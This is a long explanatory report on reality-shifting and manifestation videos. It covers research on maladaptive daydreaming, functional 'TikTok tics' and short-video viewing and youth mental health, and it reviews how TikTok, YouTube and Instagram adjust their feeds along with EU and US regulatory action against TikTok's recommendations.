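No published study appears to have followed shifters over time and measured whether they became happier, lonelier or more ill. Somer and colleagues called for such a study in 2021. The surveys and interviews published since then describe what shifters do and believe, but not how they fare afterwards.

In the posts that Somer and colleagues read, people mostly described joy and elation, and seldom mentioned bad feelings except frustration at not being able to shift. The researchers thought shifting might also provide company and a sense of competence, based on people who practise "tulpamancy", which means cultivating an imaginary companion who seems to have a mind of its own. Many of those people reported social anxiety and loneliness, and said the practice had helped. But the people surveyed had chosen to keep doing it, and people it had harmed or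 bored were less likely to respond.

Somer and colleagues also proposed a model of who manages to shift. In the model, a person first needs some natural talent, such as being easy to hypnotise, having a vivid fantasy life, or becoming so absorbed in something that she stops noticing her surroundings. She then trains herself with shifting methods, and how hard she trains depends on what influencers recommend, which stories she loves and how much she wants to escape from something. Nobody has tested the model, but it might explain why some people fail. About 10% of people respond very strongly to hypnosis, about 10% hardly respond at all, and the rest fall in between. A person's responsiveness stays fairly stable for decades. If shifting depends on the same ability, many of the shifters who blame their doubts were never likely to succeed.

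Some of them become distressed. One had been trying for two weeks and had noticed all the "symptoms", but wrote, "I feel like crying because I'm trying so hard", and described feeling useless. Another wanted a rest from trying but could not stop thinking about it, which felt "like a dull itch that never goes away". These posts don't show how common such distress is, or whether the writers were already unhappy when they started.

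### Is it like maladaptive daydreaming?

Shifting is most often compared with maladaptive daydreaming, a condition Somer first described in 2002. According to Nautilus' *The Strange Rise of Daydreaming* (2024), he was treating about two dozen people for the effects of child abuse when six of them told him they spent hours a day in fantasy. They imagined being loved, heroic or famous, often while pacing or rocking to music, and the daydreaming was interfering with their work and friendships. One daydreamer told a Reddit group that they could not even go to the toilet without daydreaming.

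Maladaptive daydreaming affects an estimated 2.5% to 4% of people. *Dissociative experiences and self-reported interoceptive traits in maladaptive daydreamers* reports that people with the condition may spend up to half of their waking hours daydreaming. Diagnostic manuals do not yet include it.

The table compares it with shifting and with lucid dreaming, using the descriptions from Somer and colleagues and Nautilus:

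| | Reality shifting | Maladaptive daydreaming | Lucid dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it starts | Scripts and deliberate methods | Needs no method | By chance or with practice, usually during sleep |
| What the person thinks is happening | Often, a visit to a real place | A fantasy | A dream |
| Usual feelings about it | Joy and pride, or frustration | Shame and distress | Mostly pleasure |
| Harm | Unknown | Interferes with life, by definition | Uncommon |

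Maladaptive daydreamers know that they are imagining, and they suffer because they can't stop. Many shifters falsely believe that an imagined world such as Hogwarts is real, yet they seem to enjoy themselves. So at least in the cases that clinicians know best, the harm of a fantasy life doesn't come from false belief. The belief might still add a harm of its own. Someone who thinks her desired reality is a real place can more easily justify neglecting this one, and Somer and colleagues worry that shifters may put off dealing with problems such as loneliness and social anxiety.

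Psychologists also link both practices to dissociation, in which people feel cut off from their surroundings, their memories or themselves. Somer and colleagues suggest that dissociation could explain the "clone" that supposedly runs a shifter's body while she is away. People deep in a daydream can do complicated things automatically and not remember them, much as a driver may arrive home with no memory of the journey.

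In *Childhood traumatization and dissociative experiences among maladaptive and normal daydreamers*, a Hungarian study, maladaptive daydreamers scored higher than ordinary ones on every kind of dissociation. Their median score for loss of control was 3.06, compared with 1.89. *Maladaptive daydreaming should be included as a dissociative disorder in psychiatric manuals* argues from such findings that the condition is a form of dissociation. The findings are correlational, so daydreaming might cause dissociation, dissociation might make daydreams more absorbing, or a bad childhood might lead to both. Some psychologists quoted by Nautilus oppose a new diagnosis. They argue that excessive daydreaming may be a sign of other disorders, and that treating it as an illness in its own right could hide them.

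Somer and colleagues placed shifting near the healthy end of the range, mainly because shifters choose when to do it. They could not rule out harmful cases, and they left open whether the practice can turn into maladaptive daydreaming.

Barnardo's, a British children's charity, takes a similar position in its guidance for people who work with children. It warns that a young person might lose touch with reality, feel compelled to keep returning, or neglect real friendships. It also says that shifting "is not necessarily risky or harmful" and that some people enjoy the meditation or the online community. One young person quoted in the guidance said that escapism leads to more anger and depression, which lead to more escapism. Another described the experience as mind-blowing. The advice to ask a child about her motives seems sensible in either case, but the risks it lists are possibilities,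 not findings about shifters.

### Tics that people learned from videos

The best-studied case in which videos may have affected viewers' health involves tic-like movements rather than wishful thinking. A tic is a sudden, repeated movement or sound. In Tourette syndrome, tics usually begin at about five or six, build up gradually and affect boys three or four times as often as girls. But from about 2020, clinics in several countries began seeing teenagers, mostly girls, who had developed dramatic tic-like movements within hours or days. Some hit themselves or blurted out obscenities. *Functional Tic-like Behaviors* (Cavanna, Spini and colleagues, 2024), a review of 21 studies, reports that the number of teenage girls in England with such behaviours rose more than fourfold.

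Doctors call these behaviours "functional", meaning they arise from how the brain is working and not from damage to its structure. The patients weren't pretending, and they usually couldn't suppress the movements. Many had watched influencers with similar tics, so people began calling the behaviours "TikTok tics".

The share of patients who reported seeing such videos ranged from about half of 105 patients at one centre to almost 60% of 294 patients in an international registry and 27 of 28 at a Danish clinic. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many other teenagers had seen the same videos. If 60% of patients and 50% of similar girls without tics had seen them, the odds of having tics would be only 1.5 times as high among girls who had watched as among those who had not. If only 10% of the girls without tics had seen them, the odds would be 13.5 times as high.

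In Cavanna and colleagues' review, the 12 studies with comparison groups compared the patients with people who had ordinary tics, not with healthy teenagers. Some also selected patients because they had become ill after watching videos. Others relied on memory, and a girl who has just developed tics has an obvious reason to look up videos about them.

The evidence from Germany is better. The country's most popular influencer on the subject was a young man, and the patients there were not mostly girls. In one study, 8 of the 13 were male. The patients' movements and phrases closely resembled the influencer's. Lockdowns or anxiety could explain why German teenagers fell ill, but not why their symptoms resembled one man's. The videos therefore very probably influenced what the symptoms looked like. It is harder to say whether these teenagers would have stayed well without the videos, because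 distressed people can develop other functional symptoms, such as seizures or paralysis.

The pandemic is the main rival explanation for these tics. Martindale and Mink (2022), in *The Rise of Functional Tic-Like Behaviors*, describe both it and social media as suspected causes. Lockdowns cut teenagers off from friends and school while they spent more time online, so the two are hard to separate. But Müller-Vahl and Edwards (2021), in *Mind the Difference Between Primary Tics and Functional Tic-like Behaviors*, date the first cases to spring 2019, about a year before the lockdowns. Similar tics can also spread without videos. In 2011, long before TikTok, 19 girls and women and one male developed them at a high school in LeRoy, New York. In a more recent cluster of eight girls at one school, all eight had seen tics in person and only three had seen them on social media.

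Most patients seem to recover. *Time is ticking for TikTok tics* (Tomczak, Worhach and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the records of 56 patients at Boston Children's Hospital after an average of about 17 months. The tics had improved substantially in 79%, but 29% were still moderately to extremely ill overall, sometimes with other functional symptoms. Over half had been through a major stress, such as a move or a death in the family, before the tics began. Almost all (93%) had an anxiety disorder, and 71% had depression.

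Tomczak and colleagues describe the improvement as independent of treatment, and patients did equally well with or without a therapy designed for tics. Treatment may still have helped, though, because nearly all the patients had medication, therapy or both, so there was no untreated group to compare them with. The passage of time could also have helped, as could the end of the isolation rules during the same period and the patients probably spending less time watching the influencers. *Functional tic-like behaviours during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Prato, Saia and colleagues, 2023) followed patients in Sicily for a year, and the Boston team cites its results as similar.

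Videos can affect people's bodies as well as their opinions, which makes it more believable that a shifter who has read about tingling will start to tingle. Those who became ill were mostly vulnerable already, so a video that does nothing to most viewers might still affect a few. But nobody wanted tics the way people want to be at Hogwarts, and the patients did not develop them by ignoring evidence. The tic cases are most closely linked to self-diagnosis. Experts judged that popular TikToks about Tourette syndrome were mostly inaccurate, and some of these patients were at first misdiagnosed with it.

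### Heavy viewing and distress

Time spent on the feed might also affect shifters and manifesters, whatever they watch. Duan and colleagues surveyed 10,048 people aged 10 to 18 in southern China once a year from 2022 to 2024, asking about short videos and their own mental health. JAMA Pediatrics published the study on 23 November 2026.

Children of the Digital Age's *Short-Form Videos and Children's Mental Health* (2026) measured long viewing, meaning more than three hours a day, separately from addictive viewing. It measured addictive viewing with an eight-item questionnaire covering signs such as trouble stopping. At the start of the study, 11.2% of participants had only long viewing, 14.6% had only addictive viewing and 10.2% had both. Most participants with addictive viewing were therefore not watching for more than three hours a day.

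Young people who reported both problems were worse off, and more so if they reported both in more than one year. For each additional yearly assessment with both, the estimated risk rose by these amounts:

| Outcome | Increase in relative risk |
|---|---|
| Behavioural difficulties | 66% |
| Suicide attempt | 63% |
| Emotional difficulties | 47% |
| Self-injury | 33% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 26% |

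These are relative increases. If 3 in 100 members of some group would otherwise attempt suicide, a 63% increase would raise that to about 5 in 100. That would be a serious difference if the videos caused it, but the study can't establish that they did.

Several researchers gave reasons to be cautious about the link between short-form video and distress in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study of short form video use and suicidality*. The study relied entirely on young people's own answers, and Nick Ballou pointed out that people with depression tend to overestimate how much they use their devices. He added that the addiction questionnaire asks whether people watch to relieve feelings such as guilt, anxiety and depression. Only someone who has those feelings can answer yes, so some of the link between "addiction" and distress is built into the questions. Joaquim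 Raduà said that a difficult family or bullying could cause both the viewing and the distress.

An invented example shows how large a false effect this last problem could create. Suppose classmates bully 2,000 of 10,000 teenagers. Half of the bullied teenagers watch a lot of videos to distract themselves from the bullying, compared with a tenth of the others. Whatever they watch, 10% of the bullied teenagers harm themselves, compared with 2% of the others.

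| | Heavy viewers | Other viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Bullied | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Not bullied | 800 | 7,200 |
| Number who injure themselves | 116 | 244 |
| Share who injure themselves | 6.4% | 3.0% |

If bullying led people both to watch more of these videos and to injure themselves, heavy viewers could be more than twice as likely to injure themselves even if the videos had no effect. Researchers can correct for bullying if they ask about it, but they can't ask about every factor that might influence both viewing and self-injury.

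Duan and colleagues also looked at participants who went from having both problems to having neither. Compared with those who had never had either, they no longer showed a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or self-injury. But their estimated risk was still 63% higher for emotional difficulties and 120% higher for behavioural difficulties. This could be explained by lasting harm from the videos, or by earlier unhappiness that led them to watch and persisted after they stopped.

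Other large studies suggest that hours of use alone are a poor predictor of harm. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* followed more than 4,200 young Americans and found worse outcomes among those with high or growing addictive use, but no link between outcomes and total screen time at the start of the study. Epocrates' *Social media use tied to health and development risks in youth* (2026) reports on a meta-analysis of 153 long-term studies that linked social media use to depression, self-injurious thoughts and lower grades. The link with depression was strongest when young people or their parents reported the use, which fits Ballou's warning.

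Comparing each child with herself over time can help show whether social media use affects symptoms. HealthDay's *Problematic Social Media Use Linked to Worsening of ADHD Symptoms* describes a study of 11,286 American children with five yearly assessments. When a child's social media use was more problematic than usual for her, her parents tended to report more ADHD symptoms the following year. Factors that stayed the same, such as her genes, can't easily explain this. However, the effects were small, and a change in her life, such as a new school, could still have caused both the problematic use and the symptoms.

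### Why would distress lead to viewing?

A girl who has had a horrible day at school can feel slightly better within seconds of opening TikTok. She doesn't have to explain herself or wait for a friend to reply, and the relief gives her a reason to open it again the next day. Shifting promises more but works in a similar way, and many shifters say they do it to escape.

Watching can also worsen the problems she is trying to escape. If she watches until two in the morning, she will be tired at school, may do badly and will have less time for the people who might help, so she has more to escape from the next night. The feed can add to this without anyone intending it, because it treats her long viewing sessions as a sign that the videos suit her.

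Either could start such a cycle and each could keep it going, so asking which came first is less useful than it sounds, though the answer does matter for what a parent should do. If the videos are mainly costing her sleep, taking the phone away at night may help a lot. But if her classmates are bullying her, the hour she spends imagining she is at Hogwarts may be the best part of her day, and taking it away would remove that relief without stopping the bullying.

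## What have platforms changed, and what do regulators demand?

A parent can take a girl's phone away at night but has little control over what her feed shows her. Platforms can remove a video, or leave it up and recommend it less often. Their removal rules hardly affect videos about reality shifting or manifestation, so changes to the feed are most likely to matter.

### Why do removal rules rarely apply?

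A tutorial on the raven method usually breaks no rule. Under *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023), an earlier version of TikTok's misinformation rules, the company removed false claims only if they might cause "significant harm", such as serious injury, psychological trauma or damage to an election. The rules explicitly excluded "simply inaccurate information and myths". TikTok (2024) left claims that might cause "moderate harm", including some health claims and conspiracy theories, on the app but kept them out of the For You feed.

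TikTok took down a video posted in May 2026 under a rule quoted in the European Commission's *Statement of reason details*. The rule covered hoaxes, harmful conspiracy theories and other false information about public safety, crises or major civic events, if it might lead to violence or public panic. The Rapture prediction might just have qualified because it announced worldwide chaos for a particular day, but a promise that the viewer will wake up at Hogwarts does not qualify. TikTok planned to replace its guidelines again on 24 September 2026, according to toolongdidntread's *Community Guidelines* (2026), so the wording may have changed.

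YouTube and Instagram also tie removal to harm. YouTube bans medical claims that contradict health authorities and carry a serious risk of harm. Meta, which owns Instagram, removes false claims that are likely to contribute to imminent physical harm. In January 2025 Meta announced it would end its American fact-checking programme, which had reduced the reach of posts that fact-checkers rated false.

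Some self-deceptive videos do break rules. TikTok's 2023 rules banned medical advice that discourages people from getting proper care for a life-threatening disease, so a creator could not tell cancer patients to skip treatment and imagine themselves healthy. A video that encourages viewers to "respawn", or leave this life for good, might break the rules on suicide, although a moderator would have to work out what the creator meant. A tutorial claiming that the CIA is hiding the secret of shifting might count as a conspiracy theory, which TikTok defined as blaming events on covert or powerful groups, but a tutorial that only cites the CIA's 1983 document would not.

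The 2023 rules also kept videos out of the For You feed if they offered "false incentives for engaging with content". That description closely fits the posts promising money to anyone who types "Amen", and probably many of the lucky girl videos whose viewers comment "I claim". It is unclear how often TikTok applied the rule to them.

Broader removal rules would be hard to write. If a platform banned the claim that the universe will pay your rent, its moderators would have to distinguish that claim from a sermon about answered prayers. They would also remove videos that haven't been shown to harm most viewers.

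### What have the platforms changed instead?

The main changes to feeds are these:

| Change | Platform and date | Default | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing out similar videos | TikTok, tests announced December 2021 | Automatic | All ages |
| Limiting repeated videos on certain subjects | YouTube, November 2023 in the US, later worldwide | Automatic | Teenagers |
| Resetting recommendations | TikTok, March 2023; Instagram, November 2024 | The user has to start it | All ages |
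| Filtering out words and hashtags | TikTok, July 2022 | Off until the user adds words | All ages |
| Asking for more or less of a topic | TikTok, June 2025; Instagram Reels, December 2025, first in the US | No effect until the user changes it | Users generally |
| Asking for less AI-generated video | TikTok, November 2025 | No effect until the user changes it | Users generally |
| Break and bedtime reminders | YouTube, 2021 | On for under-18s | Optional for adults |
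| Daily limit of 60 minutes | TikTok, March 2023 | On for under-18s, who can dismiss it | Optional for adults |
| Sleep mode and a 60-minute reminder | Instagram, September 2024 | On | Teenagers |

The platforms' automatic changes to recommendations cover only a few subjects, which don't seem to include shifting or manifestation. Users have to set the other controls themselves. Those controls could reduce shifting videos and may help a girl who is tired of them, but she has no reason to use them if she believes that one more tutorial will get her to Hogwarts.

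### Spacing out similar videos

TikTok (2021) announced it was testing ways to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting, sadness and breakups. It thought such videos might be fine on their own but "problematic if viewed in clusters". It was also trying to recognise when someone's recommendations had narrowed to a subject like loneliness or weight loss. This goes further than TikTok's usual steps to keep a feed varied. For example, Grover and Wang, who led product teams at the company, wrote that viewers will generally not get two videos in a row by the same creator or with the same sound.

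By April 2024, TikTok's list of sensitive subjects included "overgeneralized mental health information", which would cover many self-diagnosis videos. Tubefilter's *TikTok is cleaning up the For You Page* (2024) reported that TikTok would disqualify videos on these subjects from the feed. TikTok's risk report for 2025 suggests a milder approach. It describes "dispersion" models that break up runs of videos on allowed themes that may become a problem with repetition, according to Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026).

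How much this helps depends on how much repetition TikTok allows, and TikTok has not published its limit. Isola found only a statement that the company "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". If the rule only barred two mental health videos in a row, every other video could still be about mental health. In the audit by Jamie and colleagues, about 45% of the videos shown to accounts that kept watching mental health content were on that topic, and such a feed could also comply.

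TikTok also withheld the safeguards from some users. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old, took his own life in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that Nasca was in a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. In August 2026, US senators demanded answers from the company.

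Nobody can tell from this whether the changes would have saved him. Companies keep control groups to find out whether a change works, which is reasonable when they don't know. But a company that believes a feature protects children from harm needs a very good reason to withhold it from a tenth of them, and these users had not agreed to take part. Because it kept a control group, TikTok has also probably known for years how much the safeguards reduce repetition.

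YouTube's limits cover only teenagers and apply to videos that compare physical features, idealise certain weights or fitness levels, or show intimidation or fights without contact. YouTube said its advisers had warned that teenagers are more likely than adults to form negative beliefs about themselves after seeing repeated messages about ideal standards. This is unusually close to the concern about self-deceptive content, because it treats repetition as able to change what viewers believe. But the warning is about unwelcome beliefs. The published categories don't include videos that encourage pleasant beliefs, such as the same promise of good luck shown to a teenager 20 times.

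TikTok has a separate system, Content Levels, that keeps videos on mature or complex themes away from teenagers altogether. Grover and Wang reported that in two months it made more than 65,000 videos about cosmetic surgery ineligible for teenagers' accounts. It is hard to judge how well the system worked without knowing how many such videos it missed.

### Resets, filters and labels for AI

TikTok's reset, which it calls a refresh, gives users a For You feed like the one a new account gets. Instagram's reset does much the same across its recommendations. A reset clears what the recommender system has inferred about a user, but it doesn't change the user's habits. If a user still stops for every tarot reading, the feed can soon fill with them again. In the audit by Baumann and colleagues, new accounts that showed a strong interest in gaming got noticeably more gaming videos after about half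 an hour.

Filters last longer but match only the terms the user thinks to enter. Someone who filters out "manifestation" may still get "lucky girl" and "delulu" videos. A hashtag filter also can't catch a video like the one Cotter and colleagues described, whose creator boasted that she had added no hashtags. Topic controls avoid this problem by covering a whole subject, but they work only if the platform offers the right topic. A slider for a topic as broad as health or entertainment would also affect many videos the user isn't tired of.

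Users in the European Union can take the more drastic step of switching to a feed that is not based on profiling, which the Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer since August 2023. TikTok's version shows popular videos instead of personal recommendations. If a girl switches to it, watching tutorials no longer leads TikTok to show her more of them, although a widely popular manifestation video could still appear.

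TikTok's newest tools concern who or what made a video. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* that since November 2026 anyone can upload an image or video to TikTok's website to check whether it was made or edited with TikTok's own AI features. The tool looks for TikTok's digital watermark, which videos made with another company's software presumably lack, so a negative result doesn't prove that a video is real.

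In July 2026, TikTok also said it would test ways of detecting accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, financial advice and medicine (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*). This might catch an account that posts many videos of fake doctors describing ADHD. But most of the best-known shifting and manifestation creators are real people talking to a camera. Correctly labeling their videos as human-made may even make their claims more convincing.

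### Breaks and time limits

When users under 18 reach 60 minutes on TikTok in a day, they must enter a passcode to continue. They can choose the passcode themselves and can turn the limit off. YouTube's reminders are also easy to dismiss. On Instagram, teenagers get a reminder after an hour, and sleep mode silences notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to relax these settings.

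In TikTok's internal tests, the 60-minute prompt reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, according to documents made public through Kentucky's lawsuit against the company. The average could hide a larger benefit to a few teenagers, such as those who had lost track of time, but it would have fallen much further if most had stopped at an hour.

Isola points out that TikTok's risk report is where the company measures user controls by how many people adopt them, not by how their feeds change. High use of the "not interested" button could mean that it works well, or that it works so badly that people have to keep pressing it.

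### What does European law require?

The Digital Services Act gives extra duties to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks their services create, including risks from the design of their recommender systems. These risks include harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 then requires the platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks they identify.

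The list does not include false belief as a risk in itself, so a regulator worried about manifestation videos would have to connect them to a listed risk, for example by showing that they lead depressed teenagers to avoid treatment. Misleading self-diagnosis videos would be the easiest to connect because they concern health directly.

The duties can apply to a feed even if every video on it is legal and harmless on its own. One video of a girl crying over a breakup might comfort someone, but 300 in a week might make the same person feel worse. Article 34 requires the company to assess whether its feed shows people that many.

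The European Commission, which enforces these duties for the largest platforms, opened its case against TikTok on 19 February 2024. In 2026 it issued three sets of preliminary findings, on addictive design, minors' accounts and rabbit holes. These findings are formal accusations, and TikTok can read the evidence and reply to them. The Commission has not yet made a final decision on any of them.

### Addictive design and minors' accounts

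*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 6 February 2026) covers infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. In the Commission's view, constantly rewarding users with new videos shifts them into "autopilot mode". Users in this mode resemble the impulsive user in the model by Kleinberg and his co-authors, who keeps scrolling although she would rather be asleep.

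The Commission thought TikTok had ignored obvious signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It found the time limits too easy to dismiss, and thought parental controls might fail because parents need time and skill to set them up. It suggested gradually disabling infinite scroll, adding effective breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender system.

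TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

In its preliminary findings of 24 July, *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission objects that minors can make their TikTok accounts public, so that even people without an account may be able to see their videos. The For You feed can also recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to strangers, though TikTok already excludes videos by anyone under 16. The Commission wants TikTok to stop recommending minors' videos altogether, and to show them by default only to users the minor has accepted.

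This could affect shifting more than the Commission probably intended. Most respondents to the first Reddit questionnaire were teenagers, and some of the tutorials on TikTok are presumably by teenagers too. If TikTok complied, a fifteen-year-old would no longer come across a seventeen-year-old's account of shifting to Hogwarts by chance. The younger girl could still get tutorials from adults, who are more likely to have something to sell.

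### The "rabbit hole" findings

The European Commission issued the preliminary findings most relevant to self-deceptive content on 6 November 2026. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it objected that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

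Martin reports that investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day". Specialists in mental health and in system design helped them examine about 20,000 videos. One official described chains of hundreds or thousands of videos of the same kind.

The first alleged breach concerns the risk assessment. According to Isola, TikTok acknowledges in its 2025 report that repeated exposure to what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even when every video follows the rules. But TikTok rates this risk only as part of a group that includes others, such as dangerous challenges and extended use. It rated the group's risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

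The evidence for the lower rating included the number of videos TikTok had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola's objection seems decisive here. The dispersion models deal with videos TikTok allows, so a feed could show a girl 50 sad but permitted videos without changing the removal figures.

The second alleged breach is that the safeguards don't work well enough. Officials told journalists that dispersion is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. The Commission attributes the last problem to an algorithm that "prioritises showing users content based on viewing time" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds*, 2026). A girl may press "not interested" on one tutorial and then watch the next to the end. If watching counts for more, the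 system will keep recommending such tutorials.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would be a large change, because Mosnar and colleagues found that it affects TikTok's recommendations more than any other factor they tested. Someone who pauses on a tarot reading out of embarrassment would no longer be shown more because of the pause, but a committed shifter would still ask for tutorials.

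### How strong is the Commission's case?

TikTok rejects this case too. It told reporters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how the platform works (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It also said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

Outsiders can't yet judge this dispute properly. The Commission has internal TikTok documents and data that no academic audit had, but it is keeping its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. Its account of the feed fits the independent audits, but neither those audits nor the studies of heavy viewing can show that the videos made anyone ill.

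However, the Commission may not need to prove that. In a briefing on the February findings, the law firm Slaughter and May asked what exactly the Commission has to prove. Articles 34 and 35 require companies to look for risks and reduce them, so a company could break them by assessing risks carelessly, even if the harm proved small. The Commission would find it harder to show that a particular safeguard is too weak without some idea of how much harm remains.

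The procedure has no fixed deadline. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover, depending on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Stokel-Walker bases the 6% on the turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in 2025. Six percent of that would be about $11 billion. For comparison, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the Act's transparency rules, according to Lexology Pro's *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026).

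A settlement may be more likely than a record fine. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* ("EU Commission considers TikTok feed harmful"), reports that the Commission described TikTok as cooperative so far and said it wanted to fix the problem rather than punish the company. In December 2025, TikTok made binding commitments that ended an earlier part of the same case, about advertising.

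In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) of Amnesty International, which has campaigned for changes to TikTok, welcomes the case but thinks the law works too slowly. Regulators have to prove that a company's safeguards are inadequate without having first set clear standards. She wants binding design rules that companies must prove they follow. This would be quicker, but the evidence on which designs protect people is still thin, and regulators who set a standard too early might spend years enforcing one that doesn't help.

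In September 2026 the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when recommending videos to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. Much would depend on the word "solely". A platform that ranked by watch time could add one survey question a month and no longer be relying solely on engagement, but its feed would hardly change.

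### American lawsuits and the free-speech objection

The United States has no equivalent of the Digital Services Act, so much of the pressure there comes from state governments. More than a dozen states sued TikTok in October 2024, accusing it of harming children with addictive features. In nearly all of these cases, trial courts have since rejected TikTok's requests to dismiss on free-speech grounds. Those rulings allow the cases to continue but don't establish that TikTok did anything wrong.

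TikTok's objection rests on the First Amendment, which stops American governments from restricting speech. Platforms argue that ranking a feed is protected speech, like a newspaper editor's choice of what goes on the front page. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court largely agreed about feeds that a platform curates according to its own standards, but it left open whether the same applies to algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online". The states argue that TikTok's feed is of the second kind, because predicting what a girl will finish watching doesn't express any view about it.

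This argument is strongest against a feed with no content standards. TikTok's feed excludes some subjects and spaces out others, which are judgements about content. If courts fully protected such judgements, a company would have a stronger legal defence the more it interfered with its own rankings. Courts could avoid this odd result by treating ranking by watch time separately from judgements about content. A state could then restrict the use of watch time without affecting the company's decision to show fewer sad videos.

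Some states have also passed laws about feeds. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, restrict personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules for it. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged California's law, but in September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block its restrictions on feeds. The court reasoned that whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works, so a trade group could not settle the question for all its members. Individual companies can still bring their own challenges. The court did block a requirement to let minors hide the number of likes on posts.

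Both laws apply regardless of what the videos are about, which makes them easier to defend in court. A law requiring platforms to recommend fewer manifestation videos would restrict speech because of its message, and American courts nearly always strike such laws down. A state may therefore be able to stop TikTok from tailoring a fifteen-year-old's feed to her interests, but it almost certainly can't order TikTok to show her fewer manifestation tutorials on the grounds that they are false.

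Settlements can change a platform without resolving the constitutional question. TikTok recently settled with Alabama, but Commission officials told Martin and other journalists that the agreement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case. Changes made to meet European demands may not reach American users. New investors took over TikTok's US business in January 2026, and Tama Leaver, a professor of internet studies, told Stokel-Walker that the American version looked like "almost a complete fork". Jamie and colleagues ran the American accounts in their mental health audit in the first week of that month, so those results may describe a feed that Americans no longer use.

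## Do other ways of ranking or steering a feed work better?

The European Commission wants TikTok to rely less on viewing time and more on what users ask for. Nobody appears to have published a test of that change on TikTok, but platforms and researchers have tried related changes elsewhere, one of which went badly wrong.

### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

For a week in spring 2022, the Chinese short-video platform that Luo and colleagues studied tried to get people to stop watching at night. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers, as a friend might, that it was late and they should go to sleep. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a group whose feeds would favour these videos. For that group, it changed the ranking formula slightly:

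score of a reminder video = usual score + b

The platform added b, a small undisclosed constant, only between 1 and 5 a.m., and stopped once the user had received a reminder. The change therefore put at most one extra video into a feed of about 400 a day. About 18% of the group received a reminder, compared with 2% of other users.

The researchers then compared 100,000 users from each group. During the campaign, users with the altered formula spent 2.18% more time on the app overall and 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. If the campaign affected only the people who saw a reminder because of it, their late-night use nearly doubled. Eight weeks later, late-night use among all users with the altered formula was still 3.6% higher.

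Luo and colleagues call their explanation "forced exploration". The system had been in the "inaction zone" described earlier, showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. These users reacted to the reminders, and the system learned from their reactions to choose better videos for them. This would explain why the effect outlasted the campaign and why people didn't watch more live streams, which come from a different part of the app.

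The researchers could not observe the system updating, so they looked for signs of it in what people were shown. Topics that celebrity fans tended to watch took up more of the feed afterwards, as the explanation predicts. But celebrity videos themselves gained only 0.6% in the following eight weeks, while gaming videos gained 3.9%. The platform's scores also depend on the time of day, so if people who stayed up late got into the habit, their feeds may have changed partly because the platform recommends different videos at 3 a.m. Luo and colleagues also point out that celebrity videos gained most among users who had previously seen a moderate number, but the differences between those users and the rest were not statistically significant.

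A campaign to improve people's sleep slightly increased the number of astrology and fortune-telling videos in their feeds. The gain was about 3%, the second largest among 38 subjects, but these videos made up less than 0.2% of the feed, so it amounted to about one extra video per user per month.

The experiment suggests that adding good videos to a feed may not fix it. If TikTok showed a sceptical explanation of reality shifting to a girl who watches tutorials on it, and she watched to the end, the system might infer that she likes sceptical explanations, or merely videos about shifting. In the second case, it would show her more tutorials.

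### Pressing "not interested"

Users can also try to correct the feed themselves. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, had automated accounts watch videos on a topic and then try to remove it from their recommendations. Some accounts disliked the videos they had watched or deleted them from their history. Others used the buttons on new recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations on average. But in the researchers' survey of 300 American adults who used YouTube, 44% didn't know the button existed.

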